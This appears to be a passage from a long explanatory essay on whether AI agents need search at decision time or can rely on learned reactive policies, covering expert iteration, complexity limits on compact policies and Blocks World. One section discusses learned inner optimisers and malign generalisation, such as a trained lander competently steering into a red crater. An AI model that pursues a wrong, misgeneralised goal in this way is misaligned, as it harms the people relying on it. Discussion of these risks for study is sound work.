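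Hidden information is a more basic problem. Suppose a robot is looking for a charging point in the middle of a corridor with identical blank walls on either side of the charger. If the robot sees only the wall beside it, always going left fails if it starts to the left of the charger, and always going right fails if it starts to the right. When an agent sees the full state, one policy can be best from every state at once, but *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that this is not generally true when the agent sees only part of the state. The robot could go left and turn around if it reaches the end without finding the charger, but it would have to remember that it had turned.

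The best action can depend on everything the agent has observed, so the number of cases again grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^50 histories of 50 steps. The best action is the same for many of these histories, so the agent can store much less than the full history. The robot in the corridor needs only one bit of memory. *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1996) shows how to compute a policy for such problems in advance and, in some cases, turn it into a controller with finite memory.

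Learning what to remember can be difficult, even with markers like Blockhead's. Finney, Gardiol and Oates (2013), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, tested agents that had to learn to pick up a green block after removing anything on top of it. One agent received the colour and position of every block by name, so it had about 10 billion possible readings in a small world and 3 trillion in one with an extra block. The agents with markers had only 512 or 4,096 in both worlds. Finney and colleagues expected the markers to help, but the agents with markers learned less well than the one without, and the extra block made them worse.

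The markers had hidden information the agent needed. An agent looking at a red block couldn't tell whether that block was on top of the green one. Its recent history gave the answer if it had just looked up from the green block, but even its full history didn't if it had been looking at the table and then asked to see a red block. The agent also needed to interpret its history to learn a good policy, but needed a good policy to produce a useful history. When Finney and colleagues changed the pick-up action so that it always took the top block of the stack in view, a reasonable policy no longer needed any history. The agents with markers then learned as fast as the other agent in the small world and slightly faster in the larger one.

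### Heuristics and the hash game

Rohin Shah made a modern version of Chapman's case in 2019, in the online discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' argument for learned search. Hubinger and colleagues had accepted that training usually favours a network of well-tuned heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing actions, but thought this approach did not scale to chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs used a tree search written by their developers. Shah replied that with enough computing power, a very large collection of learned heuristics could play chess well. One of the group answered that heuristics do fairly well, but adding search does better. Shah agreed that search could improve a given system, but claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance.

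Another commenter answered this claim with the ten-turn game that uses SHA-256 hashes. A heuristic has to link something visible now to success later. For example, a chess player with an extra rook usually wins, so capturing a rook is usually good. The hash game has no such link, because there is no publicly known way to predict a SHA-256 hash without computing it. A string that leads to a win looks like any other, and no turn brings the player visibly closer to winning.

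The original game always starts from an empty string, so it has only 1,023 positions in which a player moves, and a small table could cover them all. The commenter also suggested a one-player version with a random starting string. A 256-bit string would allow about 10^77 possible starts, far too many for a table.

In the one-player version, a shallow search is enough to win almost every game. A player who picks letters blindly wins half the time. Trying both letters on the last turn raises this to 75%, and trying every combination for the last three turns raises it to 99.6%. A stricter rule would require a deeper search. If the first ten bits all had to be 1, a player picking blindly would win about one game in 1,000, while one who tried all 1,024 sequences would win about 63%.

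The player always sees the complete state, so the theorem applies and the best letter depends only on the current string. But the only publicly known way to find that letter is to try the continuations. A large enough network could try them internally, but it would then be searching.

After limiting his claim to "realistic" tasks, Shah became less sure that a neural network couldn't handle the one-player version, and said he wouldn't be surprised if one achieved some accuracy. The game is artificial, but Bitcoin miners do something similar when they try one input after another until a hash meets a target. Such tasks are hard for heuristics because their designers deliberately removed the patterns, so we can learn little from them about activities like cooking or driving.

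The commenters also discussed learning as a possible realistic counterexample. Shah thought that people learn reasonably well without search, depending on how loosely one defines "search". Another commenter described how their child played logic puzzles. The child began each new game with a lot of trial and error, backing up whenever an attempt failed. With practice she recognised solutions earlier, sometimes as soon as she saw the puzzle, but she went back to trial and error when the puzzles got harder or her intuitions stopped working. Shah agreed that trying out moves in simulation is search when the player has a model of the system, such as the rules of a game. He added that people usually don't have a good model and need some other method.

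## The case that the search is done in training

The child who came to recognise solutions that she had first found by trial and error suggests a third position. Hard tasks may need search, but an agent can search while it learns and use the stored results in its later decisions, which is called amortised planning. *Orthogonality is expensive* contrasts a trained network, which gives its answer in a single pass, with a planner that has to search through possible solutions every time.

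### Reaction plans as caches

The universal plans of the 1980s already relied on search done in advance. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers used a planner to build them from descriptions of what each action does. The planner received a goal but no starting state, so it had to prepare reactions for whatever situations it anticipated.

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends these plans against Ginsberg's attack as a trade of storage for response time. A cache stores results so that a computer doesn't have to work them out again. Storing a reaction for each class of situations takes space but reduces the average response time. Schoppers accused Ginsberg of arguing for one extreme, in which the agent stores little and spends its time reasoning. He thought both extremes undesirable, but defended using more space.

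His dissertation, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, describes what happens before any planning has filled the cache. The program that executes the universal plan can usually still find an action by searching, but its choice "might be both too late and seriously wrong."

Nils Nilsson proposed that one of the actions in a universal plan could be "plan". The agent would then look up its response in familiar situations and call a planner in the others. Ginsberg agreed that this got around the difficulty, but said it reduced the universal plan to a way of storing plans the agent already had, which he called a data-compaction problem. He argued that Nilsson would have to show that agents have so many stored plans that compressing them matters as much as the unsolved problems of planning. The only relevant result Ginsberg knew of was Schoppers's finding that a decision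 tree cuts the time needed to find a stored plan by about 30%. He thought most of the effort went into deciding what to do when there was no stored plan.

The objection is fair when applied to a store that returns only what somebody put into it. A neural network trained on a planner's answers also responds to situations the planner never considered, and experiments can measure how good those responses are.

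### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced a training method called expert iteration. The "expert" is a slow tree search, and the "apprentice" is a fast neural network that learns to imitate it. The method repeats four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it tried each move. It tries promising moves more often.
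3. A new apprentice learns to predict those frequencies from the position alone.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice's predictions to guide its next searches, which makes it stronger.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells. Each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The tests used a 9-by-9 board and an expert that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move.

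They first tested whether a network could replace a search. After training on about 400,000 of the expert's moves, the apprentice played without searching and won 87 of 162 games against the expert. It didn't need to reproduce the expert's choices exactly. An earlier version, trained on the first 100,000 moves, chose a different move from the expert in about 48% of positions. Learning the frequencies helped, because they show when two moves are almost equally good. A network trained only on the expert's final choices predicted those choices about as well but played worse.

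Imitation does not always work so well. In Atari games, a network that Guo and colleagues trained on 800,000 of a search program's moves played much worse than the program did.

Anthony and colleagues then put the apprentice back into the search. When the search chooses which move to simulate next, it adds a bonus to each move's score:

100 × p / (n + 1),

where p is the probability the apprentice gives the move and n is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with p = 0.5 starts with a bonus of 50, which falls to about 0.05 after 1,000 tries. The rest of the score depends mainly on the share of simulated games won, which is between 0 and 1. The apprentice therefore decides where the search begins, but the simulated games can overrule it.

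The guided search won 97% of games against the original one. It took about twice as long, but the original search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the undoubled version. Later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat the experts from earlier rounds. DeepMind independently developed a version of the method for its Go program AlphaGo Zero, which used about 100,000 times as much computation in training.

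These results support amortised planning, since a network gained the benefit of a search that used 10,000 simulations per move. They also show its limit, because searching again with the network's help worked even better.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the benefit of search comes from using it in training. They studied MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to search. On eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 9-by-9 Go, they scored a random policy as 0% and the full program as 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search when tested had a median score of 46.7%. Using a full search in training, both to choose actions and to set the targets the network learned from, raised the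 median to 90.3%, still without search at test time. Adding search at test time supplied the rest. It made little difference on most tasks but was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum.

### When a cache pays for itself

Suppose an agent must make n decisions, and each search costs s. It can search every time, at a total cost of n × s. Or it can spend C on training a network that costs p per use and gives a good action in a share q of situations. If it recognises the remaining situations and searches in those, the total is

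C + n × p + n × (1 − q) × s.

The network is cheaper overall once n exceeds C / (q × s − p).

The Hex experiment suggests some plausible figures. The tree search took about 0.3 seconds a move, so searching 400,000 positions would take 120,000 seconds. Suppose fitting the network takes another 30,000 seconds and each use of the network takes 0.001 seconds. Then C is 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours.

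| Share of situations covered (q) | Time saved per decision (seconds) | Decisions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.299 | 502,000 |
| 50% | 0.149 | 1,007,000 |
| 10% | 0.029 | 5,172,000 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 75,000,000 |
| 0.3% | −0.0001 | Never |

With full coverage, the network saves as much search time as its training took after about 12,500 games of 40 moves each, but if it covers only 0.3% of positions, consulting it takes longer than the searches it replaces.

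Novelty matters here only if it lowers q. Apart from the openings, most positions in the 162 test games were presumably new to the Hex network, yet it played as well as the search. If every situation needed its own policy, the network would help only in situations it had been trained on. With 10^20 equally likely situations, 400,000 training examples would then cover almost none of them, so the agent would have to search nearly every time.

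A changing task also limits n, because the agent may have to retrain before the network has saved as much computation as its training used. A cache can still be useful even if it never saves computation overall. A robot that must react within 0.05 seconds cannot use a search that takes 0.3 seconds, but it can use a network that took days to train.

The formula also assumes that the agent can recognise when it needs to search. Ginsberg argued that the only effective way to recognise where an approximate plan goes wrong is to label those situations explicitly. Suppose the agent cannot recognise them, always follows the network, and loses the equivalent of ten seconds of computation with each wrong action. Even without counting training, each decision then takes the equivalent of 0.001 + 10 × (1 − q) seconds on average. That is less than the 0.3 seconds for a search only if the network covers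 more than 97% of situations.

Recognising an unfamiliar situation may not be enough, because search can fail there too. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Search using the agent's own predictions raised scores only slightly up to 125 simulations, and beyond that scores dropped sharply as prediction errors built up. An accurate simulator helped more, but scores still levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. The search relied on a network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and that network did not generalise well.

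Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, were more favourable to search at the time of acting. On tasks that require fast responses, they compared it with planning that improves a stored policy in advance. Planning in advance did better in the classical versions of the two methods, but in the modern versions search did as well or better, including when the agent had to transfer what it had learned. One reason they give is that this search can still improve on the stored policy at test time.

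### Whether training would produce an inner search

In expert iteration, programmers write the search and the network learns from it. A network could also learn to search internally, and Hubinger and colleagues argued that training favours this because a search procedure has a short description. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov replies that description length doesn't measure running time. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably the shortest sorting program. To sort 20 different items, it would need about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average.

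Developers choose a network's size before training it, so gradient descent has to work within a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov imagines a network with 100 kilobytes of working memory and 50 serial steps, each with up to 100 million multiply-and-add operations, for a total of at most five billion. If evaluating one position took five million operations, evaluating 1,000 positions would use all of them. If each evaluation also took five serial steps and depended on the previous one, the network could search only ten moves ahead. It could instead use the same resources for better heuristics. Vendrov thinks that gradient descent's bias toward short descriptions, if it has one, is far too weak to make up for the computation that search requires.

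He allows for exceptions. Randomised mazes, for example, may have few patterns for heuristics to exploit, so search would take little extra computation and its simplicity could make it the better option. Evolution may also favour search more than gradient descent does, because a brain's design must be encoded in a limited genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters directly.

Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that penalising description length favours learned optimisers, while penalising computing time disfavours them because it rewards heuristics worked out in advance, during training. They also made a stronger conjecture, which they called speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimiser. The one-player hash game, which seems to leave no alternative to search, is a possible counterexample.

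Under a fixed budget, unlike a penalty on time, a network gains nothing by leaving resources unused, so an inner search loses only if something else would use them better. Hubinger and colleagues add that the ability to save and recall intermediate results makes inner search more likely, because it gives the model longer to finish its computations.

Some commenters on Vendrov's post thought he had underestimated how strongly training favours short descriptions. One argued that simple behaviours correspond to more of a network's possible parameter settings, so training from random settings is more likely to find them. Vendrov asked what the short description of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, would be. The commenter said "short" was relative and could mean 500 gigabytes. Vendrov answered that gradient descent favours functions with a low norm, a mathematical measure of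 size, and that these need not have short descriptions. They agreed that the commenter's argument needed further assumptions, such as allowing descriptions to be inexact.

Another objection is that heuristics and search can work together. A network could learn which options usually work and search only among those, much as the Hex program did. Vendrov agreed that networks might already do something like this, but he wouldn't call a process very search-like if a few steps of search only refined a nearly correct answer. Researchers have since found signs of lookahead in some networks that answer in one pass. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave two further arguments for inner search, one based on the existence of general-purpose heuristics and the other on the recursive structure of search.

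A third commenter asked what an algorithm as capable as a person would look like if it did no searching. Vendrov suggested that humans owe their success less to individual skill at searching than to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge. The commenter accepted that culture matters, but pointed out that people built steam engines without first breeding generations of better steam-engine engineers. This is the best objection to relying on caches alone, because nobody could have stored the answer in advance. But much of the search for better engines took place in workshops, where people built and tested them.

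### Heuristics that pursue the wrong thing

Vendrov suspected that, at a given level of capability, systems that search are more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations. Matthew Barnett argues in *Malign generalization without internal search* that systems without search can also fail badly. His example is an agent that works like a switchboard. It identifies which of several situations it is in and carries out the response stored for that situation.

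Suppose developers train such an agent to land a spacecraft between two flags, and the landing pad is always red in training. The agent may learn to fire its thrusters according to whether red ground is to the left, to the right or directly below. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, it will steer competently into the crater, using the responses it learned in training and never comparing possible landings.

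Barnett adds that a switchboard could become highly capable by calling complicated subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Evan Hubinger, who led the work on learned optimisation, regarded such an agent as an optimiser whose objective depends on the situation. He agreed that simple examples like the lander were possible, but thought, with some uncertainty, that an agent would need to search to be capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett replied that it was unnatural to describe a switchboard as pursuing an objective, and warned that tools designed to find an objective inside a system could miss the fault.

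The more capable agent shows that the mistake can lie in the rule that selects a subroutine, even if every search correctly solves the problem it is given. It doesn't show that search is unnecessary, because some of its subroutines search.

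## Whether a small, fast policy exists for every planning problem

Ginsberg's counting proof applies to policies picked at random, but real planning problems are not random. Most have a short description, such as a list of what each action requires and changes. The case for reactive policies would be stronger if every problem with a short description also had a small, fast policy. Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) that some of these problems have no such policy, unless a widely held belief about computation is false.

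### Polynomial limits, NP and advice

A policy is small, or compact, if its size grows polynomially with the length of the problem's description, meaning no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube. It is fast if its running time also grows polynomially. For a description of length 100, the cube is a million, while exponential growth such as 2^100 gives about 10^30.

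P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Whether P and NP are the same class is an open problem.

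P/poly is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with the help of an advice string. The advice can contain anything, including information that no program could compute, but its length must be polynomial in the input length, and all inputs of a given length must share the same advice. A trained network's parameters are similar to advice because they are fixed before the network sees the input. However long training took, only its result is available when the network runs.

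The polynomial hierarchy extends NP by alternating "there is" with "for every". An NP problem is to decide whether there is a solution that passes a quick check. A problem at the second level might be to decide whether there is a choice that works for every possible reply, and the third level adds a further choice after the reply, as in a mate-in-two chess puzzle. Most researchers believe that every level contains problems that the levels below it do not. If one level added nothing new, none of the levels above it would either, and the hierarchy would "collapse" to that level.

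### Turning formulas into start states

Jonsson and Bäckström's proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula has n variables and a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations. A clause is true if at least one of the three is true, and the formula is satisfiable if some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. Any problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT in polynomial time, so a fast method for 3-SAT would solve every problem in NP quickly.

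The proof turns every formula with n variables into a start state of a single planning problem. Each of the three places in a clause can hold any of the n variables or their negations, so there are (2n)^3, or 8n^3, possible clauses. The state records whether each possible clause is marked as satisfied, and whether each variable is set to true, set to false or not yet set. The agent has two kinds of action:

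- It can set a variable to true or false if it has not already set it. It cannot change the setting later.
- It can mark a clause as satisfied if the current settings make at least one of its three parts true.

The goal is to have every possible clause marked. In the start state for a particular formula, the clauses not in the formula are already marked, so the agent has to mark only the clauses in the formula. The actions and the goal are the same for every formula of n variables.

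Consider the formula

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3).

With three variables there are 216 possible clauses, so 214 are marked at the start. The agent could set x1 to true, mark the first clause, set x2 to false and mark the second. It could also finish in three steps by setting x3 to true and marking both clauses. But if it sets x1 and x2 to true and x3 to false, it can never mark the second clause and so cannot reach the goal.

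Six of the eight possible settings satisfy this formula, so a policy would have little trouble with it. With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 settings and eight million possible clauses. A formula may have only one setting that works, in which case the agent has to get every variable right the first time.

The plans are not especially long. The state consists of 8n^3 facts about clauses and two facts about each of the n variables. Every action makes one of these facts true and no action makes any false, so a run can last at most 8n^3 + 2n steps, or 222 with three variables.

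### From a policy to a test for satisfiability

Suppose that for every n there were a compact policy for this planning problem that chose each action in polynomial time and reached the goal from every start state that allowed it. Jonsson and Bäckström also require the policy to choose only actions that are possible, and to report success only at the goal. If it has no action to suggest, it reports failure. A computer could then use the policy to test any formula:

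1. It converts the formula into a start state.
2. It asks the policy for an action, works out the resulting state and repeats this until the policy reports success or failure.
3. It answers "satisfiable" if the policy reported success and "unsatisfiable" if it reported failure.

The answer is always right, because the goal is reachable exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The test is also fast. If the policy needed n^4 operations to choose each action, the whole run would need about 8n^7 operations. For 100 variables, that would take about nine days at a billion operations a second, whereas trying every setting would take about 4 × 10^13 years.

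The policy for each n would serve as an advice string, so 3-SAT would be in P/poly, along with everything else in NP. In the early 1980s, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. Their proof concerns questions of the form "for every x, is there a y that passes the check?" If small circuits could solve NP problems, a small circuit could find a suitable y for each x. The question would then be equivalent to "is there a small circuit that finds a suitable y for every x?", which puts "there is" before "for every". Repeating this swap would reduce any longer chain of alternating "for every" and "there is" to two parts. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, by Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, cites a later proof that the hierarchy would collapse further, to a class that researchers believe is smaller than the second level.

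If the hierarchy does not collapse, no such policy exists. This holds however anyone obtains the policy, because the advice string can be anything, so neither longer training nor a better way of writing the policy down would help. Jonsson and Bäckström mention Schoppers's rules with variables as one method that cannot get around the result.

Bart Selman had proved a similar theorem in 1994, but only for shortest plans. He showed that unless NP is contained in P/poly, there is a goal in the blocks world for which no compact, fast policy always follows a shortest plan. His theorem still allows a policy that follows longer plans, such as putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, which moves each block at most twice. Jonsson and Bäckström's result is stronger because, in their planning problem, any compact, fast policy fails to reach the goal from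 some start states that have a solution.

### Environments with simple rules

The same difficulty arises in Markov decision processes, where the theorem described earlier guarantees an optimal policy but does not limit its size. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that if a description of the process lists every state separately, a computer can decide in time polynomial in the list's length whether some policy achieves a given expected reward. But the list can be enormous. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. One sentence describes this process, but a full table of its transitions contains more than ten million probabilities.

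Liberatore asks whether processes with short descriptions always have compact optimal policies. He points out that a problem can be very hard and still have a short solution. For example, no program can decide in general whether other programs will eventually stop, but the answer for any particular program is a single bit. Training could therefore, in principle, require a vast amount of computation and still produce a small policy.

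He proves that this is not always possible, by constructing what amounts to a betting game. A random process writes out a 3-SAT formula, the agent bets on whether it is satisfiable, and the process then sets the variables at random. A bet on "unsatisfiable" always pays 2. A bet on "satisfiable" pays 2^(n + 1) if the random settings happen to satisfy the formula and 1 if they do not. With three variables and only one satisfying setting out of eight, the average payment for betting "satisfiable" is

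7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 16 = 2.875.

If no setting satisfies the formula, it is 1. The best bet therefore depends on whether the formula is satisfiable, and a compact policy that always bet correctly would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Letting the policy consult the whole history doesn't change this.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) compares the complexity of an environment's rules with that of its best policy. In one of its environments, the agent sees a formula and can either give up at once for a reward of 0.5 or set the variables one by one, receiving 1 if the formula comes out true and 0 otherwise. A circuit of polynomial size, whose depth does not grow with the number of variables, can compute the effect and reward of every action. Yet choosing the best first action is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem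 in NP. Under standard assumptions, a simple feed-forward network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the rules but not the best policy.

This is a good reason for an agent to learn how its environment works instead of learning the right action for every situation. It could store the rules compactly and work out its actions from them, although doing so could still be slow.

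In another of their environments, the best policy is simple but predicting the reward is hard. The agent evaluates the gates of a circuit one at a time and is rewarded if the final output is 1. To choose well, it only has to find a gate whose inputs it already knows, but predicting the reward can require evaluating the entire circuit. An agent that compared complete futures before each step would do far more work than the task needs.

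### Giving up size or speed

Jonsson and Bäckström also show that a correct policy is easy to construct if one of the two limits is removed. A policy of unlimited size can store an action for every state in a decision tree that checks one fact at a time. With three variables, finding an action takes at most 222 checks, but a full tree would have 2^222 entries, or about 7 × 10^66, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the Earth.

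If the policy can take as long as it needs, a small planning program is enough. Before each step, it finds a shortest plan from the current state and returns the first action. The same program works for every problem and needs only polynomial memory, but it may take exponential time.

The program has to find shortest plans because otherwise the agent might never finish. Jonsson and Bäckström give an abstract example that works like a lamp and a button. The agent only has to press the button, but it can also switch the lamp on or off. A planner that doesn't look for the shortest plan might always return a plan that switches the lamp first and then presses the button. That plan works, but an agent that plans again after every step will keep switching the lamp on and off and never press the button.

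The theorem also applies to brief search. A program that examines a polynomial number of plans before each action is itself small and fast, so it must fail on some of the same problems. The theorem therefore supports search over a reactive policy only if the agent can deliberate for a long time.

When there is enough time, search can have a huge advantage over a table. A formula with 30 variables has about a billion possible settings, and an ordinary computer can try them all, whereas a table would need an entry for each of the 2^216,000 possible formulas.

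Random choices can sometimes help. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström proved that a restricted class of planning problems has compact, fast policies that choose partly at random, if the definition of success allows for chance. Planning in this class is as hard as planning in general. On some of these problems the policy must presumably run for a very long time, since a computer could otherwise solve them quickly by simulating it. When Jonsson and colleagues compared a randomised planner with an ordinary one, neither was consistently faster. Random choices work poorly on the 3-SAT planning problem because the agent cannot undo a wrong setting.

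### Worst cases and partial success

The theorem implies that every compact, fast policy fails in some cases, but it doesn't establish how often the policy fails or whether anyone would encounter those cases. Fortnow makes a similar point about P and NP, writing that even if they differ, neural networks and programs that solve logical formulas could "work just fine on the problems we actually care about."

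Many programs that solve large formulas in practice use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which is a form of search. The program sets variables one after another until it reaches a contradiction. It works out which settings caused the contradiction, adds a clause that excludes that combination, and undoes some of its settings. The success of CDCL suggests that many practical formulas have structure that makes them much easier than the worst case, and that search can be useful on them even when it covers only a small fraction of the possible settings.

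Jonsson and Bäckström's theorem is also about complete success, and a policy that is sometimes wrong may still do fairly well. In Feng and Zhong's environment with the option to give up, an agent that always gives up gets at least half of the best possible reward. But Eric Allender and colleagues proved in 2002, under a similar assumption, that some decision processes with short descriptions have no compact policy that guarantees even a small share of the best reward.

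### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm without human input. The algorithm can also count satisfying assignments. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since published an elementary 18-page proof.

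Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a formula with n variables and m clauses, it is

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

where O(…) hides constant factors. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only slightly. With logarithms to base 2 and no constant factors, it equals n for 65,536 variables, and it does not fall to half of n until there are 2^256, or about 10^77.

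This is still much slower than polynomial time, so it does not put 3-SAT in P/poly or collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Jonsson and Bäckström's theorem and the results of Selman and Liberatore do not assume ETH, so they are unaffected.

The refutation does remove a sharper bound. If a single policy program worked for every n and took t operations to choose an action, it could solve 3-SAT in about (8n^3 + 2n) × t operations. Under ETH, t would therefore have had to be at least about

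2^(cn) / (8n^3 + 2n).

That bound is now known to be false. Before setting a variable, the policy can use the new algorithm to check whether the formula would still be satisfiable with that variable set to true. If so, it sets the variable to true, and otherwise to false. The policy never makes a mistake on a satisfiable formula, and choosing each action takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time.

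Fortnow lists other bounds that have lost their support, such as one on the time needed to find large groups of mutual friends. None of his examples concerns planning, and he notes that these bounds could still be true. The new algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, still take roughly 2^n steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The algorithm is also unlikely to be useful in practice, and Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat CDCL.

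The remaining uncertainty is whether the hierarchy collapses. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains that he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic version of the conjecture. The theorems about policies assume that the hierarchy does not collapse, which is a stronger claim, because the hierarchy could collapse even if P ≠ NP. Anyone who is 96% sure that P ≠ NP should therefore be at most 96% sure that the hierarchy does not collapse.

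## Planning problems that small general policies solve

Jonsson and Bäckström prove that some planning problems have no compact, fast policy, but their example encodes a logic puzzle, so it remains open whether ordinary tasks are as hard. Planning researchers study this question with domains, which are families of problems that share the same kinds of object and action. A general policy solves every problem in its domain without search, whatever the number of objects. The most studied domain is Blocks World, where an agent rearranges stacks by moving one uncovered block at a time.

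### Any plan and the shortest plan

Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, proved that finding a shortest plan in Blocks World is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Finding some plan is easy. Call a block misplaced unless the whole stack from the table up to that block already matches the goal. Gupta and Nau's simple method then amounts to a policy with two rules:

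1. If any misplaced block is off the table, take one with nothing on top of it and put it on the table.
2. Otherwise, take a misplaced block whose destination is ready and put it there.

Suppose a is on b, b is on c, and d is on e. The goal is to have a on e, e on b, and d on c.

| Move | Stacks afterwards, each from the bottom up |
|---|---|
| Start | c-b-a, e-d |
| a to the table | c-b, e-d, a |
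| b to the table | c, b, e-d, a |
| d to the table | c, b, e, d, a |
| e onto b | c, b-e, d, a |
| a onto e | c, b-e-a, d |
| d onto c | c-d, b-e-a |

Any plan has to move every misplaced block at least once, and the policy moves each of them at most twice, so it takes at most twice as many moves as necessary.

Here it takes six moves, and the shortest plan takes five. After the second move, d could have gone straight onto c. An obvious improvement is to put a block on the table only when no block can go straight to its destination. But the agent then has to choose which block to put there. It can finish in five moves if it starts with a, but needs six if it starts with d.

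Gupta and Nau call such a blockage a deadlock. They show that the shortest plan has p − q + r moves, where p is the number of blocks, q is the number already in place, and r is the fewest extra moves that break every deadlock. In the example, this is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Only r is hard to find, because one move can break several deadlocks at once. Always choosing the move that breaks the most deadlocks doesn't guarantee a shortest plan.

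The difference between finding shortest plans and finding near-optimal ones is large in practice. Slaney and Thiébaux's *Blocks World* offers a program that finds shortest plans for up to about 150 blocks. One of their reports on near-optimal plans is subtitled "Ten Thousand Blocks in Under a Second".

### Width

Width measures roughly how many conditions an agent must keep true while it pursues a subgoal. Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, give examples from Blocks World. Uncovering block x has width 1 because the agent removes the blocks above it one by one and needs to track only one fact at a time, such as which block it is holding. Putting x on y when they are in different stacks has width 2, since the agent has to keep x uncovered while it uncovers y.

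A low width makes a problem easy to search. The algorithm IW(k) explores outward from the start and discards any state that doesn't make some combination of up to k facts true for the first time. With N possible facts, it expands at most N^k states, and it finds a shortest plan if the width is no more than k. Lipovetzky and Geffner introduced this measure in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* and found that many standard domains have a small width when the goal is a single fact. They split the problems from past planning competitions into 37,921 single-goal problems, and IW(2) solved more than 88% of them.

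Goals that combine many facts are different. Blocks World as a whole has no fixed width unless P = NP, because IW(k) could otherwise find shortest plans in polynomial time. A domain can still have a simple general policy. In Bonet and Geffner's Delivery domain, an agent on an open grid carries packages, one at a time, to a target square. No fixed width covers every number of packages, but four rules do:

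- If you are holding nothing, move closer to the nearest undelivered package.
- If you reach the package, pick it up.
- If you are holding a package, move closer to the target.
- If you reach the target with a package, put it down.

The rules depend on knowing distances. On an open grid, a policy can compute these by subtraction alone, but in a building full of walls, determining which step leads closer to a package is itself a route-finding problem.

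A short policy can also handle chance events. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (Geffner and Geffner, 2018) discusses a car that may get a flat tyre on any stretch of road and can use spares left along the way. Each spare behind the car may or may not still be there, so with 50 spares there can be about 10^15 states. The policy doesn't need a separate entry for each state, because the spares behind the car no longer matter.

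### From ordered subgoals to a network

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea of width to work out how large a policy network has to be. It starts with backward search, which looks for an action that would achieve the goal, treats that action's requirements as new subgoals, and repeats until it reaches facts that are already true. Plain backward search may have to track a huge number of sets of subgoals. The paper's version pursues the subgoals one at a time, in order.

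Suppose the agent wants to uncover B, and A is on top of it. The last action will be to lift A off B, which requires A to be uncovered and the agent's hand to be empty. The agent should uncover A first, because doing so may fill its hand. It then has to empty its hand while keeping A uncovered. This rule has width 1 because the agent has to maintain only that one condition.

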